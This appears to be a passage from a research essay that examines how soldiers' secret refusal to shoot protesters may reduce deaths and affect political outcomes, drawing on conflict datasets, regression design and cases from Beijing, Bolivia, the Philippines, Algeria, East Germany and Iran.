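*Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson, 2021) describes a database that is even further from measuring hidden restraint. Johnson's article, as quoted in the blog post *Military mutinies and defections* (2024), defines a mutiny as collective insubordination by at least 12 soldiers who observably defy the chain of command and want a change of policy but do not seek to take power. Their demands can include less repression of civilians, so the database can help identify armies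 with open discontent. But it excludes open refusals to shoot by fewer than 12 soldiers, and it excludes soldiers who secretly miss, however many there are.

Johnson found that more than a third of mutinies were violent and that 6 percent were associated with civilian deaths. These figures don't measure how many deaths mutinies prevented. A mutiny that stopped a massacre might appear in the database with no civilian deaths, just like a mutiny over unpaid wages.

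The most promising source is the dataset on security force disloyalty by Dahl and colleagues, which covers nonviolent and violent campaigns from 1970 to 2013. In their 2025 study, they argued that a campaign's tactics affect how hard it is for soldiers to repress, fight or leave. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd, for example, may find shooting repugnant but have little reason to run away. This could explain why shirking was more likely in nonviolent campaigns and desertion in violent ones.

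Shirking is the category closest to hidden restraint, but how close depends on the coding rule. A rule that requires a whole unit to stand aside might include the 28th Group Army at Muxidi but not a rifleman who fires at rooftops. A rule that accepts any report of deliberate slackness would also include the rifleman, if someone noticed him and told an outsider. Dahl and colleagues' findings concern large-scale shifts in loyalty, so scattered individual restraint probably contributed little to them.

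When sources miss hidden restraint, researchers can underestimate how much it reduces deaths. In an invented example, soldiers held back in 40 of 100 crackdowns. The average death toll was 50 in those crackdowns and 100 in the other 60. Outside sources noticed the restraint in only 10 of the 40. The other 30 are therefore counted among the 90 crackdowns without recorded restraint, which lowers that group's average from 100 deaths to 83. A researcher comparing the two groups would estimate that restraint reduced deaths by 40 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

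That calculation assumes sources notice restraint at random. Journalists may be more likely to look for reluctant soldiers when surprisingly few people die, and a coder may treat the low toll itself as evidence of shirking. Either would exaggerate the effect. Reporters also learn more in countries with a freer press, where governments may order less killing. Coders could reduce these errors by judging soldiers' conduct from documents with the death tolls removed.

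### A regression that could estimate the effect

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. To estimate the effect of hidden restraint, each row of data should describe one crackdown by one force in one place on one day, because annual totals mix too many orders and units. The outcome should be the number of people that force killed. A simple version is

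log(expected deaths) = a + b × reluctance + controls

where reluctance runs from 0 for a force that is fully willing to shoot to 1 for the most reluctant force in the data. If b is −0.7, the most reluctant force kills about half as many people as a fully willing one in otherwise similar circumstances, because e raised to the power −0.7 is about 0.50.

The data must include crackdowns that killed few people or nobody. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) introduced a dataset for 1989 to 2019 that includes only violent protests with at least 25 casualties in a year. Suppose that four crackdowns would kill 20, 40, 60 and 80 people under full obedience and that reluctant troops halve each toll. With a threshold of 25 deaths, the remaining tolls average 60 for obedient troops and 35 for reluctant troops. The estimated reduction is 42 percent instead of 50, because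 the threshold excludes crackdowns in which restraint brought the toll below 25.

Reluctance has to be measured using evidence that predates the crackdown. Data on conscription are easy to find, but conscription seems to be a poor measure, given Johnson and Margulies's results. Confidential surveys of soldiers would be better, as would records of whether a unit came from the town where it was deployed. The regression also needs a separate variable for open refusal and defection. Without one, b would combine their effect with that of soldiers secretly missing.

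The controls should include the number of troops, their weapons and training, the crowd's size and behaviour, the campaign's goals and foreign support, and the quality of local hospitals and news reporting. Crowd behaviour is especially important. Jonathan Pinckney, cited by Perkoski and Chenoweth, found that governments repressed 12 percent of nonviolent acts but more than 70 percent of violent or mixed ones. Dragu and Gieczewski showed that security budgets are a poor control for the strength of a force.

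Some plausible controls would hide the effect of non-compliance. Soldiers who pretend their rifles have jammed save lives by firing fewer rounds, so a regression that controls for the number of rounds fired will miss the lives saved this way. Controlling for how long the firing lasted causes the same problem, because restraint can shorten or prolong it.

Unmeasured differences between countries are another difficulty. Researchers often deal with these by comparing each country only with itself over time, for instance before and after it abolished conscription. Dworschak could not use this method because too little changed within each country, and armies' reluctance to shoot probably also changes too little. Recruitment reforms made for reasons unrelated to protest, such as the end of a border dispute, would be particularly useful.

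None of these steps solves the largest problem, which is that researchers rarely know what the troops had orders to do. Leaders may choose an order with their troops' reluctance in mind, so the two vary together. In these invented cases, the reluctant troops always prevent 20 percent of the deaths that their order would cause:

| Troops and order | Full-obedience toll | Actual deaths | Reduction a researcher would infer from the willing troops |
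|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Willing troops, harsh order | 100 | 100 | Baseline |
| Reluctant troops, same order | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Reluctant troops, milder order | 5 | 4 | 96% |
| Reluctant troops, harsher order | 125 | 100 | 0% |

A leader who fears disobedience may order only warning shots, which makes the troops' restraint look far more effective than it was. But a leader may also demand more violence to compensate for reluctant troops or, as in Frugé's model, to deter them from defecting. Their restraint then seems to have no effect. Adding more countries to the comparison would not correct either error.

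Researchers could reduce the error by obtaining orders for even a small sample of crackdowns and sorting them into broad types, such as no live fire, warning shots and fire at the crowd. They could then calculate how much orders to reluctant troops typically differ from orders to willing ones. Let r be the reluctant troops' deaths divided by the willing troops' deaths, and let k be the same ratio for their full-obedience tolls. If the willing troops obey fully, the lethality reduction among the reluctant troops is

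1 − r ÷ k

If reluctant troops kill half as many people (r = 0.5) and the sampled orders suggest that k is between 0.6 and 1.25, hidden non-compliance reduces deaths by 17 to 60 percent. If k could be as low as 0.5, milder orders might explain the whole difference.

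## Judging whether restraint changed who won

Restraint can save many lives without changing who wins. In Beijing in 1989, several units held back and the government still won.

The political effect of restraint is the change it makes in the government's chance of survival, for example from 70 percent with fully obedient troops to 50 percent with the troops the government actually had. Nobody can observe this change in a single crackdown, because the government either survives or falls. A researcher has to explain how restraint could have led to the result and then look for evidence of each step.

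Restraint could change who wins in three main ways. Protesters may stay on the streets because fewer of them have died. Soldiers who notice their comrades holding back may become confident enough to refuse openly or change sides. Leaders who expect disobedience may never order their troops to shoot.

### Whether fewer deaths keep people on the streets

Killing fewer protesters might leave more people willing to return, but killings can also bring out people who had stayed at home. Zhukov (2023) argues in *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* that low and moderate levels of repression increase opposition, while repression beyond a certain threshold suppresses it.

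In Zhukov's model of armed conflict, a government and a rebel group compete for the support of civilians, who mainly want to stay alive and so support whichever side is safer, or neither. Each side tries to make supporting the other more dangerous. Governments often know less than rebels about who their enemies are, so they need more violence to have the same effect. Suppose three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as many bullets to inflict equal losses. Both sides escalate until one reaches the limit of the violence it can produce. If the government can escalate beyond what the rebels can match, civilians stop helping the rebels, who can no longer replace their losses.

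Zhukov tested the model on Chechnya, a region of Russia, using reports of 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence between 2000 and 2012. He compared government operations in each of 14 districts with rebel attacks there a month later, and weighted the data to adjust for conditions that make repression more likely, such as rugged terrain. When he fitted a smooth curve to these data, predicted rebel attacks rose from fewer than one after a month without government violence to 18 after a month with 100 operations, then fell to fewer than one after a month with 250. When he allowed for a sudden break, it came at 187 operations a month, where predicted attacks dropped from 297 to under 20.

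The evidence for a sudden break is weaker than the evidence for a rise and fall. The predicted peak of 297 rebel attacks a month is more than four times the highest number observed in any district, which was 64. The smooth curve also fitted the district data slightly better. Districts averaged only 17 government operations a month, so few observations can have been near the threshold. Zhukov then examined 71 countries and found a similar rise and fall in 60 to 96 percent of them, depending on the dataset and model. But those estimates did less to correct for differences between places where governments repress heavily and places where they don't.

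If protest movements have a similar threshold, a modest reduction in deaths will rarely change the result. In this invented example, a movement collapses if troops kill at least 100 people in a week:

| Deaths under full obedience | Deaths after a 20% reduction | Result under full obedience | Result after the reduction |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | Movement continues | Movement continues |
| 110 | 88 | Movement collapses | Movement continues |
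| 300 | 240 | Movement collapses | Movement collapses |

If T is the threshold and L is the lethality reduction, restraint changes the result only when the full-obedience toll is at least T but no more than

T ÷ (1 − L)

With a threshold of 100, a 20 percent reduction changes the result only if the full-obedience toll is between 100 and 125, while a 90 percent reduction changes it for tolls between 100 and 1,000. If a researcher considers every full-obedience toll up to 500 equally likely, the chance that a 20 percent reduction decided the result is only about 5 percent.

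Below the threshold, restraint might even help the government. If killing 50 people would bring out more protesters than killing 40, soldiers who spare ten people also keep the movement smaller.

Zhukov's data cannot show whether this happens when soldiers secretly hold back, because he counted operations, from arrests to air strikes, rather than deaths. A sweep in which every soldier deliberately missed would count the same as one that killed ten people. The model also assumes two armed sides that each punish civilians for supporting the other, and unarmed protesters do not punish civilians this way.

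Bolivia is a test closer to ordinary protest. *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* (Bjork-James 2024) reports that police and soldiers killed 101 people during President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada's second term, which lasted 14 months from August 2002. His government still gave in to striking pensioners in January 2003, to protesters against a tax in February and to a movement against gas privatization in October.

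Even a single death could strengthen the protesters. In July 2003, 350 soldiers and police went to Santa Rosa del Sara, a town where residents had blocked a highway and shut a gas pipeline valve. The troops seized the valve, but one protester died of gunshot wounds, and the angry crowd retook the valve. A day after the operation, the regional government agreed to improve the road and name it after the dead protester.

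In October, soldiers sent against road blockades killed 53 civilians in eight days. Protesters kept rebuilding the blockades, the vice president distanced himself from the government, and more than 1,500 people joined a hunger strike to demand that President Sánchez de Lozada resign. He resigned and fled on 17 October.

These events do not disprove Zhukov's theory, since 101 deaths may have been below Bolivia's threshold. But if researchers explain every failed crackdown this way, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it fairly, they would have to estimate the threshold before knowing the result. Ronald Francisco, cited by Bjork-James, found some support for both halves of the theory. After 31 massacres in undemocratic countries, the protests that followed were even larger, but further repression could still deter protesters.

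Evidence from Bolivia counts strongly against the assumption that deadly force usually ends protests. Bjork-James studied conflicts there with at least three deaths between 1982 and 2019, and found that movements won in 57 to 58 percent of the cases where they faced deadly repression. But repression consistently succeeded against guerrillas and paramilitary groups.

More hidden restraint might therefore have helped Sánchez de Lozada stay in office. If soldiers had killed five people in October instead of 53, he might have kept his vice president's support. Bjork-James offers another explanation, in which the number of deaths matters less. A government that uses force stakes its reputation on clearing the roads, and it loses when people keep blocking them. If so, restraint helps protesters mainly when it leaves the roads blocked, whether or not it saves lives.

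### Whether hidden restraint grows into open defection

Hidden restraint can encourage defection only if other soldiers notice it. Suppose a soldier would refuse openly if he thought a third of his company would support him. If he sees most of the shots going over the crowd, he may conclude that he has enough support. But hidden restraint can also delay defection, because a soldier who can secretly avoid killing has less reason to risk refusing openly. To show that restraint led to defection, a researcher needs evidence that the restraint came first and that the later defectors knew about it.

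The Philippines in February 1986 seems a promising case. On 22 February, Defence Minister Juan Ponce Enrile and General Fidel Ramos, the armed forces' vice chief of staff, turned against President Ferdinand Marcos. They based themselves in two military camps in Manila, and crowds of civilians gathered to protect them. Two days later, Colonel Braulio Balbas entered one of the camps with a marine brigade and aimed howitzers and mortars at the other, Camp Crame, then the rebels' headquarters.

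Inquirer's *Forgotten heroes of 1986 Edsa revolt* (2014) reports that the army commander, General Josephus Ramas, then ordered Balbas three times, at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40 a.m., to fire. Each time, Balbas replied that he was still positioning the guns. At 9:30, he asked the marine commandant, General Artemio Tadiar, whether the presidential palace had approved the order, and Tadiar said it had. When Balbas objected that firing would kill thousands of civilians, Tadiar told him to use his discretion. At about 11:00, Tadiar ordered the brigade back to its base, where Balbas lost command of it.

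Balbas hid his reluctance from Ramas but admitted it to Tadiar. By the time of the third excuse, he was arguably acting within Tadiar's instructions. Balbas also had an obvious reason to emphasize his reluctance, because the account comes from a report he submitted five days later to Ramos, who by then headed the armed forces and whose camp Balbas had been ordered to shell.

Balbas's delays cannot have started the defections, because several had already happened. Inquirer's *Timeline* (2014) reports that an air force strike wing defected at about 6:00 that morning, when seven armed helicopters landed in Camp Crame. By 7:30, two fighter planes had turned away instead of bombing the camp. The defections may have caused the hidden restraint. Inquirer's *Edsa ’86* argues that Balbas and other officers could not attack because that would have meant killing Ramos, whom they regarded as their true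 leader.

General Prospero Olivas, head of the Metropolitan Command, told Marcos that he could not disperse the crowds and defied an order to ask Ramas for reinforcements, according to the Inquirer's *People Power Revolution Timeline, Feb. 23, 1986, Day Two*. If he hid that defiance, he may have given others time to defect, but Enrile and Ramos had already defected.

An attack on Camp Crame could well have succeeded militarily. The Christian Science Monitor quoted a rebel navy captain as saying that the rebels had only 400 to 500 troops. Balbas had about 1,000 men with artillery. But by then the rebels had armed helicopters, a frigate had its guns trained on the presidential palace, and the US secretary of state had told his ambassador to inform Marcos that "his time is up".

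Taking the camp would not necessarily have kept Marcos in power. Suppose the attack had an 80 percent chance of success, and Marcos had a 25 percent chance of staying in power if it succeeded and a 5 percent chance if it failed or never happened. In this invented case, Balbas's delays might have saved thousands of lives but lowered Marcos's chance of staying in power by only 16 percentage points, from 21 to 5 percent. Marcos's commanders could also try again. They decided on a final "suicide assault" that afternoon, and Marcos fled the next day.

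The evidence from East Germany is thinner. The arrest directive that local Stasi offices ignored in October 1989 was part of "Plan X", which involved declaring a state of emergency and detaining large numbers of people indefinitely. According to Dragu and Gieczewski, citing Koehler, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, ordered the plan on 8 October. Because the directive was to arrest people, not shoot them, ignoring it doesn't count as hidden restraint as defined here, but it could still have affected who won. The officers may have acted out of self-interest or low morale rather than a wish to protect the protesters.

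Mass arrests might have disrupted the protests by removing their organizers. But Honecker was already losing support within the ruling party. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) explain in *Mass Protests and the Military* that other communist leaders pressed him to resign that month because they feared his hard line would bring them all down. The army stayed in its barracks. The Stasi's neglect of the directive may have encouraged this, but the Stasi and the army may both have recognized that the regime was failing. Dated messages showing that army commanders knew about the ignored directive before deciding what to do would help settle this.

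### Orders that leaders never give

Deterred orders are hard to study because there may be no document or shooting to investigate. Algeria is one of the few cases in which a researcher surveyed soldiers while leaders were still deciding how to handle mass protests.

Algeria's Hirak protests began on 22 February 2019 in opposition to President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's bid for a fifth term. The army chief, General Ahmed Gaid Salah, called for Bouteflika's removal on 26 March, and Bouteflika resigned on 2 April. Protests continued for another year and increasingly targeted the generals. Grewal (2023) recounts in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* that soldiers and police never fired on the protesters, only one of whom was killed. The Algerian military had killed hundreds in 1988.

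Grewal recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements between April 2019 and February 2020. Of the 18,744 Algerians who completed the survey, 3,993 reported military experience. He excluded people who gave inconsistent answers, did not state their rank or did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal. That left 2,235, about a third of whom were on active duty.

The survey asked whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. 73.5 percent of respondents expected it to refuse and 10.5 percent expected it to agree. Grewal asked about "the military" because soldiers might not admit their own intentions, and because they base their decisions partly on what they expect other soldiers to do. The question did not distinguish open refusal from secretly holding back.

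About 71 percent of respondents agreed that officers might want to preserve the system but that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen. Grewal reminded some respondents of the protesters' chant that the army and the people were brothers, which made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint and volunteers about 8 points less likely. A reminder that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces made officers, but not ordinary soldiers, less likely to expect restraint.

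Grewal argues that this kind of division can force generals to abandon a ruler they would prefer to keep. The regime gives the generals money and influence, but most of those benefits do not reach the lower ranks. If the generals order a crackdown and the soldiers side with the protesters, the army may break apart.

The survey supports the view that such a split was possible, but it does not show that fear of one stopped the generals from giving an order. Grewal excluded everyone who claimed to be a general, and only 70 respondents were senior officers. The survey began on 1 April, six days after Gaid Salah first called for Bouteflika to go, so it cannot show what officers expected at the time. It also missed conscripts without internet access, who may have been the least willing to defend the regime.

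The generals also had other reasons to avoid violence. The military's cancellation of elections in 1992 had led to a civil war that killed more than 200,000 people. Of Grewal's respondents, 45 percent now opposed that coup and 12 percent supported it. Those who opposed it were about 5 percentage points less likely to expect repression of the Hirak. A general who feared another civil war might have avoided shooting even if he trusted every soldier to obey.

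Hidden restraint can deter an order only if leaders learn of it or suspect it. A ruler who believes his troops shot to kill last time has no reason to hesitate, even if half of them aimed high. Intelligence reports on morale, minutes of crisis meetings and abandoned draft orders could show whether leaders expected disobedience and changed their plans because of it.

Unreliable troops could save far more lives by deterring a leader from ordering a crackdown than by holding back after an order. Suppose a leader with reliable troops has a 60 percent chance of ordering a crackdown that would kill 500 people, so the expected toll is 300. With unreliable troops, the chance of an order falls to 20 percent, and restraint would reduce the toll of a crackdown from 500 to 350, so the expected toll is 70. Of the 230 lives saved on average, 200 are saved because the leader is less likely to order a crackdown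 and 30 because troops hold back after an order. A researcher who studied only the crackdowns that took place would find a 30 percent reduction in lethality and miss most of the lives saved.

### How this compares with open defection

There is more evidence on how open defection affects who wins. Croissant and colleagues surveyed forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, in which a dictator facing mostly peaceful mass protest could survive only with the military's help. They classified the military's response as repression, a coup or a "loyalty shift", which means declining to use large-scale force despite the dictator's order or request. Their case list gives these results:

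| Military response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) |
| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) |

Leaders fell more often after a loyalty shift than after repression, but the difference of 24 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the two responses had the same effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in eight. The gap in transitions to democracy was 54 points, which would occur by chance only about once in 400 times.

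A leader's fall also doesn't mean the protesters won. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a workers' uprising, and the Communist Party then replaced its leader but stayed in power. Albrecht and Koehler found in *Revolutions and the Military* that coups during mass uprisings tend to preserve the authoritarian system. Transitions to democracy are therefore a better measure of the protesters' success, although many movements also have other aims.

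Chenoweth and Stephan estimate that major defections make success nearly 60 percent more likely, which would raise a 40 percent chance to about 64 percent. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, also found that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with the protesters. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* concludes that protests usually bring down a regime only if the military permits it. But in the endgames survey, twelve of the nineteen leaders whose militaries fought for them still fell within a year.

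As with Perkoski and Chenoweth's estimate for mass killings, defection may not have caused these differences, because generals may abandon a dictator who is already losing. *Dictators' endgames*, a later book on the same forty cases, attributes the military's choice to its leaders' strategic calculations, which could include who they think will win.

The type of regime could also influence both the military's choice and the outcome. In the endgames survey, the military used repression in nine of twelve military-led regimes but in five of fourteen led by a party. If military-led regimes are less likely to become democracies for other reasons, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of loyalty shifts. The cases are also not fully independent. Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Romania all had loyalty shifts during the same regional upheaval in 1989, so counting them as three separate tests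 overstates the evidence.

Croissant and colleagues included only protests that had already faced at least medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a dictator calls in the military only after other forces have failed. This makes the forty crises more alike, but it also leaves out any protest where fear of disobedience prevented serious repression from the start. The survey therefore cannot measure the full effect of orders that leaders held back for that reason.

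It also cannot isolate the effect of hidden restraint. The Philippine case counts as a loyalty shift, so any effect of Balbas's delays is included with the effect of the open defections around him. If a soldier secretly aims high while his army carries out a crackdown, the case counts as repression.

The survey still allows a rough estimate of the effect of hidden restraint that leads to open defection. Suppose hidden restraint raises the chance of a loyalty shift instead of repression from 30 to 50 percent, and that the military's choice causes all of the differences in the table. Hidden restraint would then raise the chance that the leader falls within a year by about 5 percentage points, and the chance of a transition to democracy by about 11. If generals often defect because the dictator is already losing, the true effects would be smaller.

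## Allowing for what governments do about unreliable troops

A ruler who expects soldiers to deliberately aim high can send other men, build a special force, post watchers behind the firing line or punish those who disobey. These countermeasures reduce restraint among those who do the shooting, so a researcher who ignores them can greatly overestimate how many lives restraint saved.

Suppose a survey suggests that 40 percent of an army would hold back if ordered to fire on a crowd. The ruler picks units in which only 10 percent would hold back, and watchers frighten half of those men into complying, so q, the share who hold back, is 5 percent. If compensation restores two-fifths of the deaths they prevent, lethality falls by only 3 percent.

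Evidence from bullet marks and witnesses at the scene avoids this error because it reflects the restraint that remained after the countermeasures. But a researcher can't apply a figure from a well-prepared government to one that protests took by surprise. Countermeasures also leave the ruler with less money, fewer men or less control, which can change the death toll too.

### Sending people who are willing to shoot

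A ruler rarely needs his whole army to clear a capital. If 5,000 men are enough, an army of 100,000 in which 80 percent would hold back still contains four times as many willing men as he needs. Finding them is hard because soldiers who hide their reluctance look like willing ones. Many rulers therefore choose men who would suffer if the regime fell.

Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, measured how far dictators had done this. Their index of "personalization" combines five signs, including paramilitary forces loyal to the dictator himself and the promotion of officers for personal loyalty. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein's Special Republican Guard in Iraq, which he created after the 1991 Gulf War, put under his son Qusay and filled with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from Tikrit.

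The study found that such forces repress uprisings more, based on 181 nonviolent uprisings in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. It compared repression after each uprising began with repression in the three years before. The effect was large in an uprising's first year and fell to roughly zero by the fifth.

This is weak evidence about restraint, because the outcome was a yearly score for a country's respect for human rights, not a count of deaths. Dictators with loyal forces may also give harsher orders, as Chin and colleagues expect, so more repression could come from those orders, fuller obedience or both.

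Loyal troops might even kill fewer people than reluctant ones in some crackdowns. A former mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011 recalled that killing three or four people at the front made the whole crowd run. Reluctant troops could face such a crowd for longer and end up killing more people.

Choosing men for loyalty tends to produce less competent forces. Chin and colleagues argue that this matters in war and intelligence work but much less against unarmed crowds. A more serious problem is that favouring some units antagonizes others. In Libya, Syria and Yemen, the security forces split during the uprisings of 2011. Choosing for loyalty can therefore reduce hidden restraint in the favoured units while making open defection more likely in the rest.

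Rulers can also turn to militias, which have looser ties to the state than the police or army. Koren and Mukherjee (2021), in *Civil Dissent and Repression*, studied 51 African states month by month from 2007 to 2011. Nonviolent protest led to more repression by militias but had no clear effect on repression by the police. Riots showed the opposite pattern, though the evidence was weaker. In seven large Pakistani cities between 2006 and 2015, militias carried out 62 percent of the repression of nonviolent dissent and 17 percent of the repression of violent dissent.

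Koren and Mukherjee argue that governments send militias against peaceful protesters because attacking unarmed marchers damages a government's reputation, and it can more easily deny responsibility for a militia. They don't attribute the choice to soldiers and police refusing to attack. They consider official forces more obedient than militias, because the state selects, pays and supervises them. In the African data, the raw correlation between nonviolent protest and militia repression is only 0.04, so the link depends heavily on the statistical model.

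Using militias affects the estimate, whatever the government's motive. If militiamen confront the peaceful crowds that soldiers would be most reluctant to shoot, the soldiers' reluctance saves few lives there. Militias may also kill more people than the government wants. In Tajikistan, the government's alliance with militias prolonged the conflict and increased civilian casualties. With militias involved, the death toll can be higher than it would have been if everyone had obeyed orders, even if some of the shooters held back.

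### Building specialised forces

A government can also divide its security forces by task, for example by training one force for foreign wars and another for unrest at home. Dworschak argues that this discourages soldiers from changing sides, because a force trained and equipped for its task is more likely to expect the government to win.

To test this, Dworschak used an index of how a country divides its forces:

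2√j + the sum of the squared shares of personnel

Here j is the number of separate forces. A country with a single force scores 3. A country with five forces scores about 5 if one has 70 percent of the personnel and the other four are equal in size. The index gives a higher score to forces of unequal size because a small force next to a large one is probably a specialist unit, while forces of equal size more likely exist to guard against each other.

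For an otherwise average country with a very low risk of a coup, the predicted probability of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76 percent at a score of 3 to 14 percent at a score of 5. That is close to the most favourable case in the data, and at the median coup risk the published coefficients imply a fall from about 42 to 16 percent. Where coup risk is very high, dividing the forces probably makes defection more likely. Rulers there often set up rival forces to protect themselves from their own officers, and they tend to neglect joint training and promote officers for loyalty instead of merit.

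These figures concern open side-switching and may not apply to hidden restraint. A soldier who is confident that the government will win has a reason to stay, but that doesn't make him want to kill. He may aim over people's heads because he expects to keep his job and serve under the same officers next year. If so, specialisation could turn some open defection into hidden restraint.

Specialisation can also lower the death toll without any disobedience, because riot police with shields and tear gas have less need to shoot.

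### Threatening and punishing soldiers

The best data on forcing reluctant men to fight come from wars. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2025) studies armies that used or threatened violence against their own soldiers. Its main case is the Soviet army in the Second World War. Officers of the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, served in the army's divisions and could punish deserters without a military tribunal. From September 1941, they also commanded "blocking" companies, which patrolled behind the front to stop men from fleeing.

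Lyall and Zhukov matched personnel records to 1,048 divisions over 48 months and compared months when a division had more or fewer of these officers. Doubling their number went with these changes in an average infantry division:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---:|
| Missing, as a share of monthly losses | −1.4 percentage points |
| Captured, as a share of monthly losses | −0.2 percentage points |
| Deserted, as a share of monthly losses | −0.06 percentage points |
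| Killed, as a share of monthly losses | +0.52 percentage points |
| Soldiers who received medals for valour | −0.34 percentage points |

The pattern suggests that the threat kept some men from fleeing, that more men died, and that fewer went beyond their orders. Lyall and Zhukov estimate that each division had two fewer men missing and three more killed each month. Their estimates look too small because they multiply each change by the number of men missing or killed instead of by total losses. If total losses stayed the same, about 16 fewer men would go missing and about 7 more would die, so the extra deaths would be fewer than the disappearances prevented.

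The NKVD sent more officers to units that it expected to flee. This would normally make the officers look less effective than they were, so their true deterrent effect may be larger than estimated. But the number of officers also rose as the war went on, and the statistical model can only partly adjust for such differences.

In a 2023 draft of the same study, Lyall and Zhukov compared two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad. In October 1941, the 168th Division had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. Among soldiers with recorded fates, 34 percent of those in the 168th died and 4 percent were taken prisoner, while in the 90th 19 percent died and 20 percent were taken prisoner. In the 168th, 1.8 percent of soldiers received medals for valour, compared with 5 percent in the 90th.

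Other factors complicate this comparison. The army had rebuilt the 90th about four days before sending it back into combat, and the division left most of its NKVD section behind. German attacks then scattered its regiments. That chaos could explain the surrenders, and it also gave small groups of men chances to earn medals as they fought their way out. About a third of the recorded soldiers in both divisions were missing, and many Soviet soldiers listed as missing were prisoners.

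The results from other wars are similar. In data on 526 battles between 1939 and 2011, armies with blocking units had fewer missing soldiers but more killed and wounded, and they lost more men relative to the enemy's losses. Countries that used such units were also less likely to win their wars. Coercion may have contributed to those defeats, but armies already losing also have more reason to threaten their own men. The 2023 draft warns against treating these relationships as causal.

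Even execution, the harshest punishment, did not reliably stop British soldiers from deserting in the First World War. The army passed more than 3,000 death sentences and carried out about 12 percent of them. In *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?*, Chen (2025) used the apparently arbitrary choice of which sentences to carry out as a natural experiment. Executions did not strongly deter later desertions overall, and desertion rose in units where the army had executed an Irish soldier. Chen's explanation is that these executions caused resentment instead of fear because many Irish soldiers considered the British command less legitimate.

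*The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty?* (Chen 2011), an earlier version of the study, compared how long a division went without another absence after the army executed a man with how long it went after the army spared one. For the sample as a whole, the results neither detected deterrence nor ruled it out. Limited evidence suggested that executing deserters reduced absences and that executing men for other offences increased them. In a separate analysis, absences rose among Irish soldiers after executions of Irish soldiers, but not among other soldiers.

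All these units served under the threat of execution, and soldiers did not know that the army spared most condemned men. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one more execution when the threat already existed, and it can't show how many men would have deserted if the army had abolished the death penalty.

### How far battlefield results apply to crowds

Desertion is much easier to detect than a deliberate miss. Roll call exposes an absent soldier, but one who fires over a crowd is still at his post and has used his ammunition. Threats that stop soldiers from deserting may therefore do little to stop them from missing deliberately. They could even increase hidden restraint, because a soldier who is afraid to refuse openly may secretly miss instead.

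The battlefield data also do not show whether the men who stayed shot to kill. Lyall and Zhukov treat deaths and wounds as signs that soldiers followed orders, but a man can stay in the line, aim at nothing and still be killed. Higher casualties show that more men were exposed to enemy fire. Troops shooting at unarmed protesters will not usually suffer such losses, so the main drawback of coercing soldiers in war may hardly apply to a crackdown.

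A soldier in battle also has his own reason to shoot, since the enemy is trying to kill him. Without that danger, a soldier facing a peaceful crowd may shoot only because he fears punishment. Threats might then influence him more, but only if someone is close enough to see where he aims, as Krad's colonel was in Douma.

The loss of initiative could reduce or increase the number of deaths. Frightened men who do exactly what they are told may stop when the order ends and kill nobody without being told to. But if the order is vague, they may keep firing because stopping too early seems more dangerous to them than killing too many people.

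Threats can also drive men away. Syrian defectors described officers killing soldiers who disobeyed, and some soldiers fled anyway. Replacing a commander is easier when the disobedience is open and his men will follow someone else, as happened after Xu Qinxian's refusal in Beijing.

Close supervision uses up men who could otherwise shoot. In the hypothetical unit of 100 soldiers described earlier, 30 men held back, which lowered the average toll from 12.5 deaths to 8.75. Suppose the commander places 20 of the willing soldiers behind the line as watchers, and they frighten 24 of the 30 reluctant men into aiming at people. Then 74 men shoot to kill, 6 hold back, and the average toll rises to 9.25 deaths.

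The watchers have nearly eliminated hidden restraint, which now prevents only 7.5 percent of the deaths that the 80 men in the line would otherwise cause. But if the commander could have trusted all 100 men, he would have needed no watchers, and the men would have killed 12.5 people. The soldiers' unreliability still prevents 26 percent of those deaths, mostly because 20 willing men are watching instead of shooting. A researcher who looked only for deliberate misses would overlook the effect of diverting those 20 men, which disappears if the commander can bring in extra watchers from elsewhere.

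### Iran in January 2026

Iran is a severe test of the idea that human reluctance limits how many people a government can kill. Protests over inflation and the falling currency began in Tehran's markets on 28 December 2025 and soon turned against the regime. They became the largest since the 1979 revolution and peaked on 8 January 2026, when the authorities cut off nearly all internet and telephone connections.

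The British Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) collects reports from news organizations and human rights groups. In verified videos and witness accounts, security forces use batons, tear gas, shotguns loaded with metal pellets, and rifles. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch found no imminent threat to life that would have justified gunfire in any of the shootings they investigated.

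Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based in London, reported that the Supreme National Security Council issued an order for live fire and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, directly ordered the killing. It attributed most of the deaths to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guard. The outlet cited sources inside the council and the president's office, but nobody has published the order. Without its wording, a researcher can't tell whether full obedience meant clearing the streets or killing as many people as possible.

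If Iran International is right about who did the shooting, the government relied on forces it had chosen for loyalty. Koren and Mukherjee describe most Basij members as unpaid, heavily indoctrinated volunteers with only basic military training. The Basij had mostly dealt with nonviolent dissent, but after 2006 closer ties to the Guard gave the regime more control over it. The death toll is therefore weak evidence of how less carefully chosen soldiers would have behaved.

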